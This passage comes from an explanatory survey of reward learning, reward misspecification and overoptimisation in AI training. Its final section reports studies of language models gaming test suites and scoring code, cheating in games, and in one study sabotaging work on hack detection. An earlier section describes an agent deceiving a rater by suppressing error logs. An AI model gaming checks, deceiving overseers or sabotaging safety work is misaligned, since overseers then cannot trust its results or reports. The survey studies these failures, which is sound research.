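The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻. L_pref is the standard cross-entropy loss, calculated with the corrected reward. The next term penalizes corrections where the written reward already agreed with the rater. The last term penalizes corrections to the preferred trajectory when the written reward ranked the pair wrongly, so the smallest penalty comes from fixing the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse trajectory. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds so that a large number of comparisons can outweigh these penalties.

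For example, suppose a feed of ten political posts earns the recommender 8 clicks and a feed of ten apolitical posts earns 5, but the rater prefers the apolitical feed. The designers could add 4 to the apolitical feed or subtract 4 from the political one. Either change puts the apolitical feed ahead by 1, so L_pref is the same for both. But if this is the only pair in D⁻, the last term adds 16λ₂ to the loss for the first change and nothing for the second.

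Lowering the worse score also helps the agent find better behaviour. If the repair instead raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, the agent could copy a mediocre policy. This happened in a grid world where the agent was supposed to water all the tomatoes. With L_pref alone, the agent learned to visit the tomatoes that the reference policy watered and didn't explore the others.

The team tested the full method on four simulated tasks:

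| Task | Problem with the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | It omits the political cost, so strict rules remain when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes | It puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars that merge onto a highway | It rewards average speed, so the cars block the on-ramp to keep traffic fast | 361 |
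| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | It rewards standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, reward repair achieved a substantially higher true return than every alternative on all tasks except traffic, where it matched a reward model learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on every task, and its policies always did better than the reference policy. The team later increased the number of runs for each main method from three to nine. Outside the traffic task, reward repair had a statistically significant lead over each competing method in at least one round.

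The tomato task shows how a written reward can help. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model trained from scratch rewarded the agent whenever it entered a square with a tomato, because the rater had preferred trajectories that visited more of these squares. The agent therefore stayed in one tomato square and collected the learned reward repeatedly, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato.

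A program generated the preferences in these experiments from the true reward, using the Bradley-Terry model, because the team considered so many expert judgements too expensive to collect. This simulated rater knew the objective exactly and made only random errors. A real person would have had to compare thousands of pandemic policies, each lasting 192 steps. The team also tested noisier answers in the tomato task. A small increase in noise made no difference, but doubling the noise, which reduces a rater's accuracy on a fairly easy pair from 90 to 75 percent, lowered performance.

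The method also needs a written reward that contains some useful information. When the team started with a random neural network instead, reward repair didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference. In the diabetes task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually lowered its true return.

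Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a variant that explores more widely, assuming returns are linear in known features. The bound doesn't cover the version they tested, which can stop improving too early. If the policy already beats the reference policy, and the written reward ranks the two correctly, the loss discourages further corrections even when a better policy exists. The experiments are good evidence that a flawed written reward can make preferences more useful, but they don't show how well the method would work with real people's judgements.

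### Where the approaches disagree

The choice between these designs depends on four questions:

1. **Can human feedback reveal what people want?** Reward models and assistance games both depend on it. Designers who write the reward rely on feedback less, mainly to find and correct their mistakes.
2. **How hard can an agent optimise an imperfect reward before the results get worse?** If small errors do little damage, a good approximation is enough. If a capable agent will find and exploit them, designers have to keep correcting the reward or limit the optimisation.
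3. **Do trained agents try to influence what rewards them?** The diagrams show when an agent could gain by doing so. If agents rarely learn to do it, removing the incentive may not be worth the loss of performance.
4. **Can designers know the causal structure they rely on?** A path-specific objective can fail if the diagram omits a route or the baseline is wrong, while a reward model can be trained without any diagram.

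## Can human feedback reveal what people want?

Human feedback is always consistent with more than one reward. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any expert's behaviour. Defenders of learned rewards reply that an agent doesn't need the true reward, only one that leads it to choose well. Critics answer that even learning such a reward assumes some knowledge of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

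### When several rewards fit the data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the defenders' reply precise. Two different rewards can produce exactly the same feedback, even when the feedback is unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if any two such rewards lead to the same result. For most of the feedback sources the paper studies, the ambiguity is harmless when the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback.

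A rater who never makes mistakes may not reveal enough about what she wants for an agent to choose well. Suppose she always ranks arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above not arriving. An agent has to choose between a slow train that is certain to be late and a fast one that is on time half the time and otherwise cancelled. The slow train is better if she values arriving late nearly as much as arriving on time, and worse if she values it barely more than not arriving. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it which train to choose. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model reveals more, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how close two options are in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the mistakes having exactly the form the model assumes.

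The reply is also weaker when the agent moves to a new environment. A system might watch a driver who often takes a bridge that is clear half the time and congested the other half. She values a clear crossing at 10 and a congested one at 0, an average of 5. A reward of 0 for clear and 10 for congested has the same average, so it predicts the same driving. In a city where the bridge is clear 90 percent of the time, crossing is worth an average of 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the next state differ between the two environments, a reward learned from demonstrations can give an action almost any average value in the new one.

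Their proof only works if rewards depend on the next state, as in the bridge example. Raters who compare clips avoid this problem because they see which outcome happened. They still can't tell the system anything about events that never occur in the training environment.

### When nobody knows how people choose

These results all assume that designers know how a person turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the process, including all her biases and limitations, that turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

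For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The opposite planner with the opposite reward therefore behaves exactly as the original person does:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Suppose a user always picks an apolitical feed over a political one. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the user | Value of apolitical feed | Value of political feed | Feed that would serve her best |
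|---|---|---|---|
| She picks what she values most | 1 | 0 | Apolitical |
| She picks what she values least | −1 | 0 | Political |
| She picks the apolitical feed whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching her in more situations can't distinguish between the first two accounts, because they predict the same behavior in every situation. This problem is worse than the one with the driver, where data from a second city would help.

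When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the second account is about as simple as the first. The third is probably simpler than the true account, because it only has to list what she does, while the true account also has to describe the size of each of her biases. Their example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

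"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that designers have to add normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, because no observation can supply them.

This result is easy to exaggerate. Nobody seriously thinks that people choose what they want least, and we can easily add the assumption that they usually don't. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

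It can be hard to tell what people want even in ordinary cases. Suppose a user reads political posts until two every morning and says she regrets it. Perhaps she wants to read them and her regret is a passing mood, or perhaps she wants to sleep and can't stop reading. Both explanations fit her behaviour, and people who know her may disagree about which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, and that what a person says about her own values can change with the order of the questions.

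### When the assumed model is wrong

Designers pick a model of human choice and hope that it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how close it has to be. One common model assumes that people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Skalse and Abate proved that this model still leads to the best policy if the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. She can make many mistakes, and her mistakes needn't fit the exponential pattern. The method fails if her most frequent action is a mistake, as with the user who stays up reading. It can also fail if designers are wrong about how much she discounts the future or how she thinks her environment works.

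*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Bradley Knox and colleagues, questions another part of the usual model, the assumption that raters judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

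Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse the robot does than it could have done. From the starting point, the best possible return is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot can still finish with −5, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, it can finish with at best −9, so the regret is 4. In a simple delivery game, this model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. In later work, members of the same group found that designers who wrongly assume people judge by summed reward do limited harm once they correct for one pitfall.

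A rater who doesn't see everything can cause more serious trouble. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues consider an agent that installs software for a person who sees only a log. In an example with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A rater who sees errors in the log gives 0. One who sees no errors thinks there is an 80 percent chance of success and so gives 4.8.

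If the agent leaves the log alone, its average rating is 2.4. If it suppresses error messages, every log looks clean and the average rating rises to 4.8, although the average true value is still 3. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault can also raise the rating. If the agent prints a detailed report that proves success but inconveniences the user by 1 point, a successful installation earns a rating of 5 instead of 4.8, while its true value falls from 6 to 5. They call this overjustification, and they prove that under certain conditions RLHF must produce at least one of these faults.

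Both faults can occur even when the rater is rational. She draws a sensible conclusion from what she sees, but the reward model is trained as if she had judged what happened. Designers who know what she saw and how she forms beliefs can try to correct for this. Lang and colleagues show that the correction sometimes recovers the true values up to a constant, but not always. For example, if she believes a clean log means success with probability 0.8 and hidden failure with probability 0.2, her rating of 4.8 for that log fits values of 6 for success and 0 for hidden failure (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8), but it also fits values of 5 and 4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8).

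People may also not know yet what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres to find out what she likes and settles on thrillers. The paper assumes only that her average loss, compared with always choosing her favourite, shrinks towards zero as she learns. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite.

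But no method is guaranteed to find out how much she likes everything else, however long it observes her. Her record could be the same whether she finds comedies nearly as good as thrillers or can't stand them, so a recommender that runs out of thrillers has no basis for choosing what to show next. The observer learns more from someone who keeps making mistakes of a known kind. If her choices settle into the exponential pattern that Skalse and Abate examined, the share of each genre shows how much she likes it relative to the others. The error-prone rater had the same advantage over the perfect one.

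More questions don't necessarily solve these problems. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers feedback with a consistent bias in a small fraction α of cases. The learner has to decide between two possible worlds with different best answers in those cases, and loses L if it decides wrongly. After n comparisons, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

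(L/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε)

ε is how far the labels lean from an even split. If the bias affects 1 percent of cases and the labels there split 60 to 40, κ is about 0.081, and after 1,000 comparisons the learner still loses at least 11 percent of L. Gaikwad argues that someone who could flag the biased cases would solve the problem, because the learner could then ask about only those cases and take a majority vote. By his formula, about 230 labels on flagged cases would reduce the expected loss to 1 percent of L.

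This remedy doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions. In one possible world, the first answer is better and raters favour the better answer 60 percent of the time. In another, the second answer is better and raters favour the better answer 40 percent of the time. The first answer wins 60 percent of comparisons in both worlds, so designers can't tell them apart however many labels they collect. The lower bound still holds, but it understates the difficulty. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a rater with one set of values gives the same answers as a rater with the opposite values and the opposite bias. Flagging the cases would help only if designers had other evidence about them, such as a measured outcome.

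### Teaching a reward model which features matter

Some biases are easier to deal with because designers can name them. Raters tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn to reward length or agreement for its own sake. Researchers who work on causal reward modelling try to prevent this. They use "causal" to describe the features of an answer that make it better, not the agent's incentives, which are the subject of causal influence diagrams.

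Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, begin with a feature that the designers have declared irrelevant, such as length. They sort answers into bins by length and train the reward model on

loss = L_pref + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss on raters' choices. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between the score distributions in two bins, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. This penalizes the model if long answers score differently from short ones.

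If longer answers really are better on average, this penalty removes some of the reward for quality along with the bias. A second version applies the penalty separately to the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. Long answers can then score higher overall if raters prefer them more often, but length should not affect scores within each group.

To test both versions, Wang and colleagues planted a bias. For questions where the user guesses the right answer but expresses doubt, they put "Yes, you are right" before the preferred response 80 percent of the time and before the rejected one 20 percent of the time. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test question.

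| Reward model | Questions where all 50 responses used the phrase |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Penalty across all answers | 62.64% |
| Separate penalties for preferred and rejected answers | 19.78% |

The version with separate penalties did much worse on another task, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews that mentioned the feature behind the planted bias, its accuracy averaged about 58 percent, compared with 74 percent for the standard reward model and 88 percent for the single penalty. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so for now a designer can't know in advance which version will suit a task.

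Designers also can't name every bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CausalRM, that doesn't require them to. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and calculates a score from it. CausalRM splits this information into two parts and calculates the score from the first part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict raters' choices from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make that predictor fail. A third network has to rebuild the original list from both parts, so training can't throw information away. A penalty also limits how much information the first part holds.

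Yang and colleagues also planted a bias, putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the preferred training answers, 20 percent of the rejected ones, and 30 percent of all test answers. A standard reward model trained on this data picked the preferred answer 59.2 percent of the time, 11.4 points less than a standard model trained on clean data. CausalRM picked it 70.6 percent of the time, a drop of 1.7 points. On clean dialogue data from the same source as its training data, CausalRM beat the standard model by a smaller margin, 72.3 percent to 70.6. It wasn't the best on every test set, and it did slightly worse than the standard model on competition mathematics problems.

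These are good results, but it isn't clear why the method should ignore the planted phrase. The phrase predicts raters' choices in the training data, and nothing in the loss marks it as irrelevant. The limit on information may have filtered out the phrase here, but it isn't guaranteed to filter out other biases.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a system can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones by comparing raters. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. A system that knows who gave each judgement can keep accuracy and clarity, which both raters respond to, and discard length and flattery. The paper proves that this method recovers the right features if the raters vary enough, rewards are linear in the underlying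 features, every rater cares about all the features that matter, and no irrelevant feature influences every rater.

If both raters enjoy flattery, the system keeps it, because nothing in the data distinguishes flattery from accuracy. This limits what we can conclude from the success of InstructGPT's reward models with new labellers, because a bias shared by all the labellers would have produced the same result.

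The first condition is just as hard to meet. If only one rater cares whether an answer is readable for someone with poor English, the method treats readability as a bias and removes it.

### Is there one thing to recover?

Most reward models pool everyone's judgements as if they came from one person. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

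Suppose 60 percent of raters rank a political feed first, a mixed feed second and an apolitical feed third. The other 40 percent rank the mixed feed first, the apolitical feed second and the political feed third. If designers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the political feed wins 60 percent of its comparisons, the mixed feed 70 percent and the apolitical feed 20 percent. The reward model therefore scores the mixed feed highest, although a majority prefers the political one. If the designers leave out the apolitical feed, the political feed scores highest.

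Nobody decided to use this voting rule, and the winner depends on which options the designers happened to include, though the mixed feed may well be a good compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what instructions she had, affects the judgement. In their test on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, using the ranges cautiously made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers when a prompt was designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

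A single person can be divided in the same way. Drago and colleagues' model learns a separate reward for each objective. They let a rater say either that two options are equally good or that she can't compare them. They follow the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that a rational person may have no preference between two options, and that forcing her to choose misrepresents her.

Suppose one trip is 3 points better than another for speed and 3 points worse for safety. The difference in total score is zero, so a Bradley-Terry model of the total predicts that either trip is equally likely to be preferred, as it would for two identical trips. Drago and colleagues add a score for "can't compare" that grows with the spread between the objectives. With one simple choice of settings, their model gives "can't compare" a probability of about 94 percent. For a trip that is 3 points better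 on both objectives, it predicts a clear preference with a probability of about 84 percent.

The extra answer has drawbacks. Designers have to know in advance how many objectives there are, and there is generally no single best policy. The method instead looks for policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, and someone still has to choose among them.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target even if designers could measure them perfectly. People form preferences from their values and reasons, which a ranking of their preferences leaves out. Two users may both prefer an apolitical feed, one because politics bores her and the other because she is ill and needs to stay calm. The second user's preference will change when she recovers,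 but designers could not predict this from a record of her choices. They also doubt that all of a person's values fit on one scale. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards.

Defenders of learned rewards can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that someone still has to find out what a standard such as "be a good assistant" requires in a particular case. The obvious way is to ask people, whose judgements will contain the same biases, gaps and disagreements as their preferences. Defenders can also say that the right target was always what a person would want if she were well informed and had time to think. But raters cannot simply report that, so this answer makes the target harder to observe.

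The proposal does change what designers ask and whom they ask. A rater who enjoys flattery may well choose one response when asked "Which answer do you like?" and another when asked "Which answer would a careful doctor give?"

### A test that could decide it

No experiment can rule out the possibility that a user picks what she values least. The practical question is whether plausible models of human choice lead to different results. Researchers could test this by collecting feedback from a varied group of people, fitting rewards to it under several such models, and training a policy on each reward. They would then run the policies in a new environment. Months later, the same people would learn everything the policies had done, including anything they had missed at the time, and judge the results.

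If people endorsed all the policies at similar rates, and preferred them to the best policy trained on a written reward, the ambiguity would matter little in practice. Feedback would not be enough if models that fit the original data equally well led to policies that people judged very differently, because designers could not have known which one to trust. Even this test assumes that people's later, better-informed judgement should count for more than their first. Most people would probably accept that, but the user who regrets her late nights shows that it isn't always obvious which judgement is the considered one.

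## How hard can an imperfect reward be optimised?

A reward learned from feedback is probably wrong somewhere, because the feedback fits more than one reward, and so is a hand-written one. Some errors are harmless. A recommender rewarded for clicks first learns to stop showing posts that nobody wants, which suits both users and designers, but problems start if it keeps finding ways to get more clicks after that.

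People often describe this pattern with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exam results, which reflect what students know until the pressure to do well leads some to cheat.

### When a proxy can be hacked

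Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy return can never mean a lower true return. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

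In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the first set is truly worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small errors in the values can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

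These examples assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can choose at random, even the proxy for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 in both proxy reward and the value of its cleaning. One that always cleans the kitchen earns no proxy reward, but its cleaning is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues considered the set of all policies, including random ones. They proved that, in every environment, a proxy reward is hackable over this set unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks them all equally.

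Like Abel and colleagues' procedure for finding a reward, the proof treats a policy's return as a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. We can picture each policy as a point with these weights as its coordinates. Each reward then has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Let u₁ and u₂ be arrows of length 1 in these directions, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction u₁ − u₂ changes the two returns in proportion to

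u₁·(u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos θ
u₂·(u₁ − u₂) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the step raises the first return and lowers the second. The step is possible from any policy with room to move in that direction, so the result holds for any set of policies with some volume. Designers can't avoid it by considering only policies with near-optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets have volume.

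Useful unhackable proxies can exist for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that they exist for every finite list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equally, so every proxy is either perfect or useless.

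In the theory behind reward repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a guarantee that covers only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. An intermediate policy reached during training could still score well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to learn that policy. The theorem therefore shows that designers can almost never rule out hacking by inspecting the reward alone, but it doesn't show that hacking will happen or how bad it will be.

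### Why results improve first and then get worse

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true return often rises at first and falls later. Suppose a recommender controls x, the share of its posts that match the user's interests, and y, the share with sensational headlines. Let the number of clicks be 2x + y, and the real benefit to the user 2x − y. Training that always takes the steepest route to more clicks raises x twice as fast as y, until x reaches 1.

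| Stage of training | x | y | Clicks | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, better-matched posts more than make up for the sensational headlines. After that, only the headlines can bring in more clicks. More generally, the set of possible policies has flat sides. Training that reaches a side has to turn and follow it, and each turn may lead away from the true reward. The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards and with further training.

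If designers know the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy from the true reward, they can stop in time. They should stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < |r| sin θ

where |r| is the length of the proxy reward's arrow. In the example, θ is about 53 degrees and |r| is about 2.24, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 clicks per unit of distance and the second only 1, so training stops where the benefit peaks. But if the true benefit were 2x + 0.5y, carrying on would have raised it from 2.25 to 2.5. The rule gives up this gain because it guards against the worst reward within the angle.

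Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small environments with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell, but this figure reflects how the team drew its rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a real designer's reward would fail. The drops were less severe for short-sighted agents, which fits the reasoning behind MONA. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also does not protect against drops if the designers underestimate θ.

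### Why a small average error can still be dangerous

Designers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts which of two answers people prefer. Suppose a model ranks 999 of 1,000 possible answers perfectly but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is the worst. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include that answer, so the model ranks 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises its score gives the worst answer every time.

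In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of a policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and optimised policies against the others. When the policy picked whichever of several answers the reward model scored highest, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's true performance was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. With PPO it was 0.61. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

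Under PPO, the most informative tests of a reward model compared very good answers with middling ones, because training moves the policy towards answers that score highly. Testing more answers to each prompt also made accuracy a better guide to the trained policy's performance. Random label flips are a mild kind of error, however. If raters all prefer flattery, the errors consistently favour flattering answers, and a policy can exploit them more easily.

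### Stronger agents with flawed written rewards

In 2022, two groups measured what happens as optimisation increases, one with hand-written rewards and one with learned rewards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and increased the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
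|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic rules | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
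| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Omits the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The most worrying result is that behaviour can change suddenly as networks get larger. When the reward was average speed instead of commuting time, small neural networks slowed the traffic a little to let a car merge. Above a certain size, they stopped the car on the ramp instead. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped either, because it was strong in most of the tasks.

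Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In the Atari task where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The four harmless proxies show that a wrong reward can sometimes be optimised much harder without making the results worse. In the Atari task with the shooting penalty, larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they scored more points, as the designers wanted.

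### A formula for over-optimising a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They called this model's score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimised language models against these smaller models.

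Their measure of optimisation is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The fitted number α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the gold reward to about 0.66, although the proxy would score the chosen answer higher.

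Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. This is more convincing evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data alone.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance.

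This seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, at equal distances from the starting policy. Pan and colleagues varied size far more, and their larger agents found strategies that the smaller ones never tried. The language models might not have had a similar threshold, or two sizes might have been too few to reveal one.

The curves also help identify the reward models' errors. Suppose the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward and the noise had equal variance, a proxy score 2 points above average would mean an expected gain of 1 in true reward. The gain would be smaller than the proxy score suggested, but the true reward would never fall. It did fall, so the reward models must have had other errors, such as high scores for unfamiliar answers.

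*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. These results partly answer how errors in preferences would show up in DPO, a question Rafailov and colleagues had left open.

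### Reward hacking in recent language models

By 2025, developers were training language models heavily on verifiable rewards such as test suites, and the models had started to exploit the tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1 percent of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacks matched what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

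Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini designed *ImpossibleBench* (2025) so that nobody has to judge which solutions are hacks. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass is a hack, such as code that returns a special answer for the faulty test. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time.

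In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of automatic check to games. They gave language models a file system alongside games such as Wordle and planted four opportunities to cheat: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that would insert text into the opponent's prompt. A program recorded each time a model used one. Across twelve models, the share of three-game sequences with a hack, averaged over the four types of opportunity, ranged from 8.5 percent (GPT-5.4) to 28.5 percent (Grok 4.1 Fast).

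The averages combine very different rates across models and types of hack. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28 percent of sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in only 8 percent but read its opponent's instructions in 34 percent. A developer who had tested a model for only one type of hack would have learned little about the others. In most of the games, hacking became more common as the difficulty increased. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

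Each model played only five sequences per game, so the exact rates are uncertain. A model that opens a solution file while looking around a file system might not be trying to cheat. But none of the models had trained on these games for the experiment, which suggests that their earlier training had given them a tendency to look for shortcuts.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether learning to hack rewards can lead to other kinds of bad behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. Around the time the model learned to hack, it also got worse on tests of quite different behaviour. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward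 hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

The experiment shows that a faulty test suite can cause harm beyond bad code. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about hacks beforehand.

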